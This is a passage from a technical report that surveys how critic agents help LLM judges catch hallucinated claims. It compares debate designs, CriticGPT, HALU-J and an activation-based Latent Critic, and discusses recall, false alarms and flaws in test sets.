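#### Choosing what to check

A 300-word answer may contain 15 or more claims, and each can take several searches to check. A critic therefore does best to start with specific claims that evidence could settle and that would matter to the user if false. It can't object to claims it never selects, so this selection limits how many errors it can find.

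Findeis and colleagues' tool avoids the problem by checking every atomic fact and letting the final judge decide which ones matter. It saves work at an earlier step, where a language model answers questions about each response, such as whether running code would help to assess it. If no tool seems useful, an ordinary judge gives the verdict.

A critic can also object to the wrong things. *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (Wahi, 2026), a field report on systems that improve their own prompts, describes an AI agent that reviewed a contract and flagged a 36-month term that broke the rules. The LLM judge failed the agent for not flagging a stray semicolon instead. A critic with the same priorities would fill its list with trivial objections.

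#### Finding evidence

A critic can compare a claim with the source, search the web, or run a calculation or a program. The rice answer has no source document, so the critic searches for the study.

| Claim | Evidence | Result |
|---|---|---|
| *Bacillus cereus* spores can survive cooking | Advice from food-safety agencies | Supported |
| Reheating may not destroy the toxin | Advice from food-safety agencies | Supported |
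| Harlow and Pettersen published the study in 2016 | No trace of the paper or the journal | Probably invented |
| Rinsing cuts bacterial growth by 83% | No other source gives this figure | Unsupported |
| Many people cook more rice than they need | Not checked | |

A failed search doesn't prove that a reference is invented, since a search engine can miss an obscure paper. If the journal can't be found either, it is much less likely that the search engine just missed the paper. The critic should report what it searched for as well as its conclusion.

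#### Stating the objection

A useful objection identifies the claim, the fault and the evidence. Here the critic might write: "The answer cites Harlow and Pettersen (2016) for an 83% reduction. Searches found neither the authors nor the journal. The figure has no other support, but the advice to discard the rice does not depend on it."

The judge can check this objection, but it would have to take "the reference looks suspicious" on trust. For the same reason, the judge in *LexAgentHallu* must return the passage responsible for each violation it reports.

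#### Handing over the list

The primary judge reads the objection, lowers the score from 9 to 5 and marks the answer as containing a hallucinated claim. Its revised verdict is that the safety advice is sound, but the reference and the figure should be removed.

The critic's evidence shows that an answer has a fault, but not how much the judge should lower its score. An answer that cites an invented study can still give good advice to someone deciding whether to eat old rice, but a publisher of health leaflets might reject any such answer. The developer has to set the penalty in the judge's instructions or with a fixed rule.

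Pointing out a fault may not be enough, because the judge may already have noticed it and mistaken it for a strength. In one of Wahi's cases, a software library caught every error and silently discarded it. A human expert would treat that as a defect, but the LLM judge gave the library 4 out of 5 and praised its error handling as defensive. A critic would have had to explain where the library hides errors and why that is harmful.

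### Critics, defenders and advocates

Several published designs have the critic argue with other agents, often in roles borrowed from a courtroom. *DEBATE* (Kim, Kim and Yoon, 2024) uses a devil's advocate, an agent that argues against a judgment. *CourtEval* (Kumar, Nargund and Sridhar, 2025) adds a defender to answer the critic. *Debate, Deliberate, Decide (D3)* (Harrasse, Bandi and Bandi, 2024) uses advocates and a jury but no dedicated critic. Wahi proposes a design with four roles.

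| Design | Order of moves | What the objector attacks | Reported result |
|---|---|---|---|
| DEBATE | A scorer rates a text, a critic attacks the rating, and the scorer revises it. A commander coordinates them. | The judge's score | Correlation with human ratings of 0.592, against 0.517 for a single judge |
| CourtEval | A grader rates a text, a critic attacks the rating, a defender answers, and the grader revises it. The cycle can repeat. | The judge's score | 0.621 on the same test |
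| D3 | Advocates argue for each of two answers, a judge scores the arguments, and a jury votes. | The rival answer, if anything | Agreement with human verdicts of 85.1% or 86.3%, against 72.5% for a single judge |
| Wahi's proposal | An examiner lists facts, an advocate and a challenger argue over them, and an adjudicator decides. | The work under review | Not tested |

#### DEBATE and CourtEval

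In both designs, the critic starts from the judge's score. In the rice example, it would ask whether 9 out of 10 is justified. That might lead it to check the reference, but the roles don't require a search.

CourtEval's prompt tells the critic to challenge the score "as thoroughly as possible", so the critic may well object too much, and the defender is there to counter that. In one example, the grader gave a summary 3 out of 5, the critic argued for 1, and the defender argued for 2. The grader settled on 2, which was also the human rating. In another, the critic argued for 2 and the defender for 3, and the grader rightly sided with the critic. The researchers selected these examples, so they illustrate the roles but don't show how often each agent is right.

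A defender could also persuade the judge to accept an error. It might reply that the Harlow and Pettersen paper is real but hard to find, and a judge without its own evidence would have to decide which agent sounds more convincing.

The CourtEval paper is unclear about whether the defender sees the critic's argument. In the text, the defender responds to the critic, but in the algorithm, both agents respond separately to the score. A defender that hasn't read the criticism can only defend the score in general terms, so a developer would have to choose between the two designs.

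The correlations in the table measure how closely an evaluator's ratings follow human ratings of coherence, consistency, fluency and relevance. They come from 1,600 summaries of news articles, with GPT-4o in every role. Consistency, which is whether a summary agrees with its article, is the criterion most closely related to hallucination. The correlation for consistency was 0.582 for the single judge, 0.638 for DEBATE and 0.669 for CourtEval.

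These are gains in ranking summaries, and an evaluator can rank summaries well without identifying which statements are false. The figures also need an independent check. Kumar, Nargund and Sridhar ran all the LLM evaluators themselves, including DEBATE. In their results for Gemini on a set of conversations, CourtEval's correlation is exactly 0.010 higher than DEBATE's in all eight comparisons. Separate measurements would rarely differ by the same amount every time.

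Each round of CourtEval takes about three times as long as a single judge. In a test on 30% of the summaries, performance improved up to the fourth round and then fluctuated, so the best setting, four rounds, takes about twelve times as long. The researchers also found recurring errors in CourtEval's fluency ratings, such as penalizing small grammatical slips too heavily and preferring formal wording, so adding a critic did not stop the evaluator from overreacting to style.

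#### D3

D3 compares two answers using one of two protocols. In the one that uses less compute, three advocates argue for each answer at the same time, and the judge scores the combined arguments. In the other, each answer has one advocate, and the two argue for up to five rounds, seeing each other's arguments and the judge's feedback. A jury of five agents then reads the transcript and votes. Each juror has a persona, such as a retired professor of ethics or a technology entrepreneur.

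An advocate has a reason to expose a false claim in the rival answer, but neither advocate gains from mentioning one that both answers share. Because its task is to persuade, the advocate for the rice answer would probably present the invented study as a strength.

On MT-Bench, the two protocols averaged about 3,050 and 4,650 tokens (pieces of words) per comparison, compared with 850 for the single judge. Agreement with human verdicts rose by 12.6 and 13.8 percentage points. As with CourtEval, agreement doesn't measure how many false claims the system found.

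#### Wahi's four roles

Wahi designed the roles for judging software. The examiner records facts about a program, such as which errors it handles, and is not allowed to comment on its quality. The advocate argues for the highest score these facts support, and the challenger argues for a low one. The adjudicator checks the challenger's findings against the examiner's facts and writes its reasons before giving scores.

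The challenger also has fixed penalties. For example, a confirmed critical resource leak, where a program fails to release a resource it acquired, limits the robustness score to 2 out of 5. The penalties are meant to stop a lenient judge from acknowledging a serious defect but still giving a high score.

Wahi has not run the full design and makes no claim about its performance. One argument for it is that firm constraints worked better than advice when he tried to improve a single judge. However, two of his attempts added such limits to the judge's prompt, and neither beat the original version. The limits may work better once a separate agent has to confirm the defect, but a model can still misapply them. A program that enforced the maximum score would remove that risk.

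The design would also need a search tool to work on the rice answer. Wahi's examiner reads only the work under review, which is reasonable for code because many defects are visible there. If it read only the rice answer, it would record that the answer cites a study but couldn't discover that the study is invented.

#### Do these results show that critics catch missed errors?

Yu (2025), in *When AIs Judge AIs*, reviews several of these systems and attributes their success to diverse perspectives: "an error that one agent overlooks might be caught by another". The review doesn't test this explanation with experiments of its own. The evidence it cites there is that CourtEval and DEBATE correlate better with human ratings, which could be because they catch missed errors or because they use the rating scale more as people do.

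The review's discussion of MAJ-EVAL, a system whose agents take roles such as clinician and medical researcher, comes closer to showing that a critic finds what a primary judge misses. Yu reports that the system caught fluent medical summaries containing a hallucinated claim. But Yu gives no count and compares the system with ROUGE, a measure of word overlap, rather than with an LLM judge, so the result does not establish that a critic adds to what a primary judge finds.

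### What makes a critic different from the judge

If the critic finds an invented reference that the primary judge misses, the reason could be that the critic had to object, answered a narrower question, had evidence, or was independent of the judge. Most published systems change several of these at once, so developers can't tell from the results which ones are worth adding.

#### The duty to object

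A judge can give the rice answer a high score for its clear explanation and sensible advice without naming any faults. A critic agent has to object, so it must look for the answer's weakest point, and a precise figure from an unfamiliar journal is a good candidate.

The duty to object can also stop agents from agreeing too easily. Kumar, Nargund and Sridhar found that in ChatEval, where agents discuss a text as equals, one agent could win another over with a wrong but convincing score. ChatEval reached a correlation of only 0.524 on their summaries, barely above the single judge, while DEBATE reached 0.592. This suggests that a dedicated critic contributes more than extra agents do. But the two systems also differ in how the agents interact and how they reach the final score, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the duty to object.

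The closest isolated tests changed a single model's instructions. As described earlier, models reviewing scientific manuscripts caught more errors when told to verify the content. Wahi tightened a judge's score definitions to make it less lenient, but got no improvement. The judge's scores matched the reference scores for 24 of 54 software repositories, compared with 25 before the change. Neither test forced the model to object, whereas CourtEval's prompt nearly does. A cleaner experiment would give the same model the same answer and evidence, and change only whether it is told to assess the answer or find fault with it.

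#### The narrower question

Length, clarity and tone can count towards a verdict on whether an answer is good, but not towards a verdict on whether a cited study exists. The critic splits the rice answer into claims so that it can check the invented reference separately from the roughly 270 words of sound explanation around it.

*LexAgentHallu* sorts errors into 27 types in seven categories. Its judge uses a separate prompt for each category, so that each call covers only a few related errors. For example, one call checks for faults in legal authorities, and another checks for mistakes in tool use.

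Wu and Aji's experiment with separate ratings supports asking narrower questions, since GPT-4 judged factual accuracy better when it rated accuracy separately. But in the earlier test on written reasoning, judges that looked for omissions became worse at finding contradictions and hallucinations. A critic that checks only references would find the invented study but could miss the dangerous advice about reheating. Asking several narrow questions can cover more errors, but it requires more calls and creates more chances for a false alarm.

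#### Independence from the judge

A judge that has praised an answer may defend its verdict when asked to reconsider. Wahi tested a related effect by having a judge write its reasons before its score, so that it no longer had to justify a number it had already given. With the same scoring criteria, this change raised exact matches from 23 to 28 of the 54 repositories and reduced the average error from 0.72 to 0.57 points on a five-point scale.

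The result supports the idea that an early verdict influences the reasoning after it, but the effect is small and comes from single runs. The original prompt had already matched 25 scores before several failed revisions. A model tuned to human scores supplied 39 of the 54 reference scores, so the test mostly measured agreement with another model.

A separate critic avoids this problem only if it assesses the text independently. The critics in DEBATE and CourtEval receive the judge's score before they respond, and CourtEval's critic also receives the judge's reasons. Neither critic has an earlier verdict to defend, but a favorable assessment from the judge could still influence what they check.

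A critic is also more independent if it runs on a different model from the primary judge. Yu warns that agents built from one model can share its blind spots. A second copy of the judge, with no search tool, could accept the Harlow and Pettersen reference as plausible, just as the first did. Even different models can miss the same errors, as Jain and colleagues' 14 judges of programming feedback did.

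Yu cites work by Liang and colleagues (2024) in which an LLM judge favored the side that used the same model as itself. If that holds for critics, a judge might discount a correct objection from a critic that uses a different model.

D3's experiments test the number of jurors and their personas, but not whether different models make independent errors, because GPT-4-Turbo played every role.

| Jury | Agreement with human verdicts on MT-Bench |
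|---|---|
| One juror, no persona | 72.5% |
| One juror with a persona | 74.8% |
| Five jurors, no personas | 81.3% |
| Five jurors with personas | 85.1% |

Most of the gain came with the larger jury. Harrasse and colleagues also report that personas helped on subjective tasks but added only 0.5 percentage points on objective ones, which include factual questions. Giving a critic a food scientist persona would therefore probably do little to help it detect an invented study.

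The table also casts doubt on the value of the advocates. A single juror without a persona scored 72.5%, the same as the ordinary judge that heard no arguments. If that juror read the arguments, they didn't improve its score. If it didn't read them, then the step from one juror to five also added the debate, and their effects can't be separated using this table. The breakdown by task is also puzzling. D3 with personas scored about 81% on both objective and subjective tasks but 85.1% overall, which is possible only if the breakdown leaves out many of the questions or uses a different sample.

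#### Access to evidence

A critic has to compare a claim with its source, because suspicion alone can't reliably tell an invented study from a real but obscure one. Of the four differences, evidence has the clearest isolated test. In Kumar, Pothuneedi and Bandak's experiment, judges generally told false claims from sound ones better when they had the source.

Often no source is available, so the system has to find or produce the evidence. Findeis and colleagues tested this with three tools: the web fact-checker described above, a program that runs code, and a version of that program for checking mathematics. A language model then receives the results in a single prompt and picks the better of two answers. The system is a judge with tools rather than a full critic, because no agent is assigned to raise objections.

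For the factual test, GPT-4o-mini wrote two long answers to each question, and the researchers put errors into one of them. The programming test paired a correct solution with a faulty one by GPT-4. The table gives the share of pairs in which the judge chose the correct answer.

| Task | Judge | Without tools | With tools |
|---|---|---|---|
| Long factual answers | GPT-4o, simple prompt | 63% | 81% |
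| Long factual answers | GPT-4o, detailed ArenaHard prompt | 78% | 80% |
| Hard programming problems | GPT-3.5 Turbo | 31% | 71% |
| Hard programming problems | GPT-4o, detailed ArenaHard prompt | 38% | 72% |

The fact-checker improved the judge with the simple prompt by 18 percentage points, but the judge with the detailed prompt by only 2. The detailed prompt, which asks the judge to write its own answer for comparison, had already improved the judge by 15 points without any search. A developer who tested the tool only with the simple prompt would greatly overestimate its value.

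Besides adding evidence, the tool also splits the answer into claims and uses a new prompt for the final decision, so part of the remaining gain may come from the narrower question. Researchers could isolate the effect of the search by running the same steps without its results.

In the programming tests, judges without tools chose the correct program in only 26% to 42% of pairs, which is worse than guessing. The faulty programs came from GPT-4 and the correct ones from an existing collection, so the judges may have preferred the style of a language model. Running the programs eliminated the preference for faulty code. The evidence from running them appears to have corrected a style bias, although the researchers did not vary style separately.

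Tools helped on only some tasks. On 116 arithmetic problems that GPT-4o had failed to solve, the detailed judge without tools beat every version with tools. On another mathematics benchmark, the version with tools did better. On simple programming problems, where GPT-4-class judges already scored above 97%, tools reduced accuracy by up to 9 points. Findeis and colleagues suggest that running code added noise to judgments that were already nearly perfect.

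They also examined 30 errors the judge made with tools. In nine, it used the wrong tool, for example by checking facts when the better response was a refusal on safety grounds. In 18, it was also wrong without tools.

The fact-checker relies on a language model to interpret search results, so it can still misjudge a claim after searching. If a search for the rice study returned a real paper on food storage by another researcher named Harlow, the model might treat it as confirmation.

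## How many false claims critics find and how many they invent

A critic's recall means little without a count of its false alarms. An invented error can do more damage than a judge's unexplained "incorrect" because the critic gives a specific and often plausible reason for it.

The best-known early measurements come from OpenAI, whose researchers built critics to help human reviewers rather than LLM judges. Some of these critics reviewed summaries, where their objections could be about false claims, and others reviewed code.

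### Critiques of summaries

In *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators*, Saunders, Yeh and colleagues (2022) trained a language model to criticize short summaries. Each summary answered a question about a passage, which the critic could also read. In one example, the summary describes a story's setting as a medieval kingdom, and the critique points out that it is a video game.

Measuring recall requires errors that the researchers already know about. They had people write misleading summaries, each with a hard-to-spot flaw, and describe the flaw. Other people then looked for problems in the summaries. They found the intended flaw 27% of the time on their own and 45% of the time with eight critiques from the model.

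The writers of the misleading summaries also judged which objections were valid. They accepted 73% of those from unaided reviewers and 71% of those from reviewers with the critiques. With the critiques, valid objections rose from 0.62 to 0.96 per summary, which implies that invalid ones rose from about 0.23 to about 0.39. If the critiques had only made reviewers more suspicious, a larger share of their objections would probably have been wrong. Precision barely changed, which suggests that the critiques also helped reviewers tell real flaws from imagined ones.

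The 45% describes people who could ignore the critiques or find the flaw themselves, so it isn't the critic's own recall. Most of the model's critiques were about omissions from the summary, and objections to inaccurate statements rose only modestly, so the figure isn't recall for hallucinated claims either.

Every summary in this test had a flaw, so it can't measure how often the critic would invent a flaw in a sound one. Saunders and colleagues trained the model to write a critique even when the summary was perfect. A separate score estimated whether there was anything to criticize, and a developer who left it out would get an objection to every answer.

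They also compared how well the model could tell that an answer was flawed with how well it could name the flaw. Larger models wrote better critiques, but their ability to name flaws showed no clear sign of catching up with their ability to detect flawed answers. The researchers suspect that models have relevant knowledge that their critiques leave out. A system that acts only on written critiques may therefore miss errors that the same model would have flagged if asked whether the answer was flawed, yes or no.

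### CriticGPT and bugs in code

CriticGPT is a version of GPT-4 that OpenAI trained to find bugs in code written by ChatGPT. In one example, a program was supposed to open files only from a directory called "/safedir", but it checked only that the file's path started with those characters. CriticGPT objected that a directory with a similar name would also pass.

To train CriticGPT, McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues (2024, *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*) paid contractors to insert subtle bugs into code written by ChatGPT and describe each one. The contractors then rated several critiques of the altered code. The researchers trained a reward model on these ratings and used it to train CriticGPT.

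CriticGPT was tested on inserted bugs and natural ones, and both sets are skewed. Contractors were told to check that an LLM critic missed each inserted bug in at least one of three attempts, which made those bugs unusually hard for critics. But the inserted bugs also resembled CriticGPT's training data more than the natural ones did. The natural bugs came from answers in which a human rater had already pointed out a problem, so they were easier than average for people to find.

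#### Catches and invented bugs

CriticGPT and ordinary ChatGPT with a suitable prompt both caught substantially more of the inserted bugs than the contractors who reviewed the same code. The contractors reported a median of five years of Python experience and took about 50 minutes per review. McAleese and colleagues think the contractors did worse mainly because they made fewer comments.

According to the paper's abstract, contractors preferred model-written critiques to human ones 63% of the time on natural bugs. AIwire (2024) gives the same figure as a preference for CriticGPT's critiques over ChatGPT's, so it is worth checking which comparison a citation refers to. Either way, the figure measures preference, not detection rate.

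CriticGPT and ChatGPT both invented bugs and raised trivial complaints far more often than people did. CriticGPT did so less often than ChatGPT, but McAleese and colleagues still describe its rate as quite high. Critiques with more objections were more likely to include the real bug, but also more likely to include a false one.

The researchers used this trade-off to control the critic. For each program, they generated 28 candidate critiques and chose the one with the highest value of

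reward model's score + λ × number of passages criticized

A larger λ favors critiques with more objections, so, much like a lower threshold, it leads the critic to both catch and invent more bugs. Training, however, gave CriticGPT both higher recall and higher precision on natural bugs than a version of ChatGPT with a similar amount of training. This is good evidence that a critic can get better at telling real errors from imagined ones.

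In another test, contractors started from CriticGPT's comments and could delete, edit or add to them. They often deleted comments and less often added any. The resulting reviews were about as complete as CriticGPT's own and contained fewer invented or trivial problems, but still more than reviews written by people alone. The contractors mainly filtered CriticGPT's comments, and a primary judge would have to do that filtering in a system without people.

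#### From code to other answers

These results may not carry over to factual claims. A human reviewer can often confirm a bug by running the program, as the contractors were free to do, but needs a source to confirm that a historical date is wrong. OpenAI reports on its alignment blog that a later AI code reviewer also had better recall and precision when it could run code and read the whole repository. OpenAI puts precision ahead of recall to keep the reviewer usable, arguing that defenses often fail because they are impractical.

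McAleese and colleagues had CriticGPT criticize answers from ChatGPT's training data that a contractor had rated "flawless". Most of these answers were not code. When CriticGPT reported a problem, a person reviewed the answer with the critique in view. In 24% of these cases, the reviewer confirmed a problem that substantially lowered the answer's rating. When a second contractor rated "flawless" answers again without a critique, 6% received a similarly poor rating.

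The 24% covers only answers that CriticGPT flagged, so the comparison favors the critic less than it seems to. Suppose the critic flags 250 of 1,000 "flawless" answers. If 24% of the flags lead to a serious problem, the review finds 60 bad answers. Rating all 1,000 again would find the same number, so the critic saves people from reading 750 answers but doesn't find more bad ones. If it flagged 500 and the rate stayed the same, the review would find twice as many.

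The 24% figure means that about three quarters of the flags did not lead to a serious problem. Some of those objections were probably right but minor, so three quarters isn't the share that CriticGPT invented. The 24% also includes problems of every kind, and false claims may be a small part of it.

### Factual claims with the evidence supplied

In *HALU-J*, Wang, Chern and colleagues (2024) trained a small model of the same name to check factual claims for hallucinations. The model receives one claim and several pieces of evidence, some of them irrelevant or deliberately misleading. It sorts the evidence by relevance, writes a critique of the claim, and labels the claim true, false or neutral. The table gives the share of labels it got right.

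| Test set | Mistral-7B, before training | HALU-J | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|
| ME-FEVER (several pieces of evidence) | 78% | 91% | 83% |
| FEVER (one piece of evidence) | 82% | 90% | 88% |
| HaluEval | 57% | 65% | 81% |
| KBQA | 68% | 76% | 84% |

HALU-J beat GPT-4o on ME-FEVER and FEVER, which supplied its training examples, and lost to it on the other two sets. Training improved the small model on every set, but much of its lead over GPT-4o seems to come from having trained on similar examples. These results are accuracies, so they don't show whether HALU-J more often missed false claims or rejected true ones.

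Kumar, Pothuneedi and Bandak tested a judge that lists errors and works much like a prompted critic. When given the right passages, it had a recall of about 92%, but it also raised 7.5 false alarms per error-free answer, by their automatic count. A recall above 90% is therefore not enough to recommend a critic.

### A critic that reads the model's internal states

The critics above read finished text. The Latent Critic, a 2026 system, tries to use a model's activations, which may contain signs of an error that the text doesn't show.

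*Actionable Hallucination Detection* (Vijayvargiya and Lokesh, 2026) looks for invented details in tool calls, the structured commands a language model uses to operate other software. It counts any value that the conversation doesn't support as a hallucination. For example, if a user asks for a flight from Melbourne to Sydney without giving a date and the model sends the booking tool the date 26 March 2027, that date is a hallucination, even if it is plausible. The paper does not test factual claims in prose.

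The Latent Critic is a small set of extra weights attached to the model that writes the tool call. It processes the same text as the model, and when the call is complete it prints a short label such as "ok", "wrong_tool" or "ungrounded: date". Vijayvargiya and Lokesh trained it on 16,000 labeled calls. It names the faulty detail, but unlike a prompted adversary, it has no instructions to attack the call and makes no argument.

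The outside judge used for comparison is a separate model with 4 billion parameters, trained on the same examples and labels. It sees only the text. Both detectors are specialized, so the results don't show how well a large general-purpose judge would do.

#### Recall at a fixed false-alarm rate

The main measure is AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. Like d′, it measures discrimination. The curve plots recall against the false-alarm rate as the threshold moves from strict to loose. AUROC equals the probability that the detector gives a random hallucinated item a higher suspicion score than a random one that isn't hallucinated. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect ranking gives 1.

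For calls written by the model Qwen3-4B, the Latent Critic had an AUROC of 0.966 and the outside judge had 0.915. The table shows the share of calls with invented details that each one caught, which differs widely at some thresholds.

| False-alarm rate | Outside judge | Latent Critic | Latent Critic, tasks from another benchmark |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 28% | 39% | 39% |
| 5% | 63% | 76% | 69% |
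| 10% | 71% | 97% | 81% |
| 20% | 83% | 98% | 88% |

At a 10% false-alarm rate, the outside judge missed 29% of the invented details and the Latent Critic missed 3%. Because the false-alarm rate is the same for both, a greater tendency to flag details can't explain the difference. The figures in the first row are less certain because the main test contained only about 300 calls, so a 1% rate means one or two false alarms.

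The advantage also depended on the model. With calls from Llama-xLAM-2-8B, the AUROC was 0.926 for the critic and 0.903 for the judge. On tasks from the other benchmark, these fell to 0.649 and 0.630, too low for either to be much use. Access to the activations of the model that wrote the call helps only if they reflect that something is missing. In one kind of failure, the user specifies "2 PM", the tool needs a full date and time, and the model invents the date. The critic sometimes misses the invented date because the user did supply the time.

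Vijayvargiya and Lokesh let the Latent Critic block suspicious calls and send the model an error message. The model recovered in 37% of cases when the message named the invented detail, compared with 24% when it only mentioned that the call contained a hallucination. Naming the detail also reduced the share of sound calls wrongly blocked from 9.4% to 2.9%, although the detector was the same. This is probably because the vague message led the model to guess repeatedly, which gave the critic more confusing calls to assess. On the other benchmark, the difference in wrongly blocked calls was within the margin of error.

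#### Errors and length

Vijayvargiya and Lokesh also checked whether longer calls were harder to assess.

| Length of the call in characters | Latent Critic, AUROC | Outside judge, AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| 51–89 | 0.966 | 0.894 |
| 90–127 | 0.965 | 0.926 |
| 128–173 | 0.980 | 0.968 |
| 174–853 | 0.955 | 0.903 |
| Longest tenth (292 or more) | 0.865 | 0.803 |

Neither detector got steadily worse with length. Both did worst on the longest tenth of calls, but that group has only 31, and the drop is within the uncertainty.

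The outside judge's errors correlated weakly (0.173) with the length of the call's arguments, which are the values the model fills in. Length accounts for about 3% of the variation in the errors. The rank correlation was lower, at 0.113, which suggests that a few very long calls contributed much of the 0.173 correlation.

A weak correlation can still matter on average. If a judge erred on 20% of calls, and the correlation between making an error and the call being in the longer half were 0.173, it would err on about 27% of the longer calls and 13% of the shorter ones. But the AUROC values above don't show a pattern that clear.

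No output feature that the researchers examined, including length, correlated with the Latent Critic's errors by more than 0.091 in either direction. With about 300 calls, chance alone could easily produce a correlation that size, and it could also account for much of the gap between 0.091 and the judge's 0.173. The evidence that the critic is less sensitive to length than the judge is therefore weak.

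These results don't measure length bias as defined earlier, because the longer calls were not padded versions of the shorter ones. The longer calls may contain more details or longer free text, which would give a detector more to check. Even the longest call, at under 900 characters, is shorter than many chatbot answers.

### How far the test sets can be trusted

Recall and false-alarm rates are accurate only if the test set correctly labels which items are hallucinated. Two studies from 2026 found faults that invalidated a striking result. Both studies concern judges, but the same faults would distort a critic's measured performance.

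#### Hallucinations that nobody generated

A common way to build a test set is to ask a language model to write a false answer to pair with each correct one. Ballı (2026), in *The Test Oracle Problem in Synthetic LLM-as-Judge Corpora*, did this in Turkish. One judge, GLM-5.2, appeared to be much worse in Turkish than in English, with a selection accuracy of 64% against 96%. The gap showed up first in a sample of 50 items and again in a sample of 500. When a different model wrote the false answers, GLM's score rose to 100%, which seemed to show that it had trouble with one particular model's writing.

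The actual cause was a software setting that limited replies to five tokens, which was enough for a judge to answer "A" or "B" but not for a model to write a false answer. Of the supposed hallucinations, 81% were the cut-off start of a polite phrase such as "Of course", 12% were copies of the correct answer, and the rest were other fragments. None was usable. With the limit corrected, 98.8% of the false answers were valid, and GLM scored 100% on them too.

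A larger sample, a replication, a plausible explanation and a controlled experiment had all made the false result more convincing. Ballı found the fault only by reading the answers.

On such a test set, a critic's measured recall could be too low or too high. Even a perfect critic would miss 12% of the items, because they are copies of the right answer and it can't correctly object to them. But a critic could easily object to a meaningless fragment and get credit for detecting a hallucination that isn't there.

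Ballı compares this with the test oracle problem in software engineering, the lack of an easy automatic way to decide whether a program's output is correct. There is no such check for a hallucination written by a model. If a script instead tries to make a correct sentence false by replacing a number, another script can at least confirm that the text changed. To demonstrate this, Ballı had a script silently skip 20 of 50 replacements, and a simple comparison of the texts found all 20. But the comparison doesn't prove that the new sentence is false. If a town has 25 schools, changing "more than 20 schools" to "more than 15 schools" leaves the sentence true.

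For model-written test sets, Ballı recommends reading 15 to 20 items from each combination of model, language and prompt. The number n needed to have probability C of seeing at least one faulty item, when a share p of them is faulty, is

n ≥ ln(1 − C) / ln(1 − p)

Reading 13 items gives a 99% chance of seeing a fault that affects 30% of items. If the fault affects 5%, the same chance requires reading 90, and a reader who stops at 20 has only a 64% chance of seeing it. The advice therefore works for a broken pipeline but not for occasional bad items.

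The two OpenAI studies were less exposed to this fault because people wrote the flaws and described each one. Several studies in this report use HaluEval, which has a different limitation. Ballı found that the correct answers in its question set average 2.2 words, so results on those questions are weak evidence of how critics perform on long answers.

#### Reported errors counted as hallucinations

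A sentence can mention a false claim without asserting it. For example, the sentence "The booking record lists Lisbon, but the task says Barcelona" mentions the wrong city to point out a conflict. A judge that looks for anything incompatible with the facts may count this sentence as a hallucination.

*A Contradiction Judge Counted Reported Teammate Errors as Hallucinations* (Rodrigues, 2026) corrects an earlier version of the same study. Three AI agents planned a trip together, and one of them had instructions with the wrong destination. When every agent could read the others' messages, the measured hallucination rate rose from 0.289 to 0.554. The earlier version attributed this rise to the error spreading from one agent to the rest.

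Rodrigues then had three LLM judges from different companies label each fact in the saved outputs. They had to distinguish a wrong value that the agent asserted from one that it only attributed to someone else. In his notation, the rate that the original judge measured is a sum:

H_M = H_A + H_T

H_A is the rate of errors that an agent asserted, and H_T is the rate of errors that it only reported. Sharing messages raised H_T by 0.220 and changed H_A by −0.021, which is indistinguishable from zero. Of 50 outputs from the other agents, none asserted the wrong destination and 49 attributed it to another agent or source. The original judge was therefore mostly penalizing agents for reporting errors, which is what a critic is supposed to do.

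Rodrigues withdrew the earlier conclusion, but the new one is also tentative. Only 10 trials had full message sharing, no person has checked the labels yet, and later trials showed either a small increase or a decrease in asserted errors, depending on how he combined the judges' labels. Still, the large original effect clearly depended on counting reports as errors.

The problem is likely to be worse for critics, because a critic has to mention false claims to object to them. Suppose a critic writes, "The answer says the treaty dates from 1951, but the source gives 1957." A careless judge could count 1951 as the critic's own hallucination, and a developer would conclude that the critic invents errors, although it caught a real one. A critic can make a similar mistake when an answer mentions a common myth only to correct it.

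#### Answers with the wrong label

A test set may also label a flawed answer as sound. In the OpenAI study, a second contractor gave a poor rating to 6% of the answers that the first had rated "flawless". Suppose 60 of 1,000 answers labeled sound contain an error, and a critic flags 80% of those 60 and 5% of the other 940. It will flag 48 flawed answers and 47 sound ones. The researchers would count all 95 as false alarms and report a rate of 9.5%, nearly twice the true rate of 5%.

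Some labels are debatable. One of HALU-J's test claims is that the Aegean Sea is far from the Black Sea. The dataset labels it false because straits connect the two, but that depends on what the reader means by "far". In the tool-call study, a user asked for an email on some topic, and the Latent Critic flagged the subject line and text because the model had made them up. Vijayvargiya and Lokesh note that human judges might accept this, since the user had left the wording to the model. Only one person labeled their evaluation data, so they can't estimate how often human judges would disagree about such cases.

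#### A handful of cases

Developers often test a critic on a few examples of their own. *LLM-as-Judge for Hallucination Detection*, a post by the developer choeyunbeom, describes a critic that checks analyses of company reports against passages from the reports. The critic flagged all three analyses with invented claims and one of the three sound ones, apparently because it treated paraphrases as unsupported. That is a recall of 100% and a false-alarm rate of 33%, which the post reports as 100% sensitivity and 67% specificity.

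With three cases of each kind, a standard 95% confidence interval runs from 29% to 100% for the recall and from 1% to 91% for the false-alarm rate. These results are consistent with both an excellent critic and one that is worse than guessing. The hallucinations were also easy to spot. One was about Tesla's research spending, in an analysis that should have been based on Apple's annual report.

The developer acknowledges the small sample and suggests at least 30 to 50 cases per category. With 50 hallucinated answers and a recall of 85%, the margin of error would be about 10 percentage points. Reducing it to 5 points would take about 200 hallucinated answers. Measuring the false-alarm rate as precisely would take a similar number of sound answers.

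## Whether a judge decides better after hearing a critic

A critic helps a judge only if the final verdicts improve. Counting the critic's correct and false objections doesn't show whether they do, because the judge may reject a valid objection or accept an invalid one. A fair test therefore treats the judge and critic as one system and scores its final verdicts.

### Rules for combining a judge and a critic

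In the invented example of 100 answers, the primary judge flagged 5 of the 20 hallucinated answers and 4 of the 80 sound ones, while the critic flagged 17 of the hallucinated answers and 16 of the sound ones. Suppose the critic makes one objection to each answer it flags, and its 17 objections to hallucinated answers all name a real error. The result then depends on the rule that turns objections into verdicts.

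| The system flags an answer if | Caught (of 20) | False alarms (of 80) | Recall | Precision | Balanced accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| the judge alone flags it | 5 | 4 | 25% | 56% | 0.60 |
| the critic objects | 17 | 16 | 85% | 52% | 0.83 |
| either of them flags it | about 18 | about 19 | 90% | 49% | 0.83 |
| both flag it independently | about 4 | about 1 | 20% | 80% | 0.59 |
| the judge checks the objection and upholds it | 16 | 4 | 80% | 80% | 0.88 |

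The third and fourth rows assume that the two models make unrelated errors. In the last row, the judge upholds 16 of the 17 valid objections and 4 of the 16 invalid ones.

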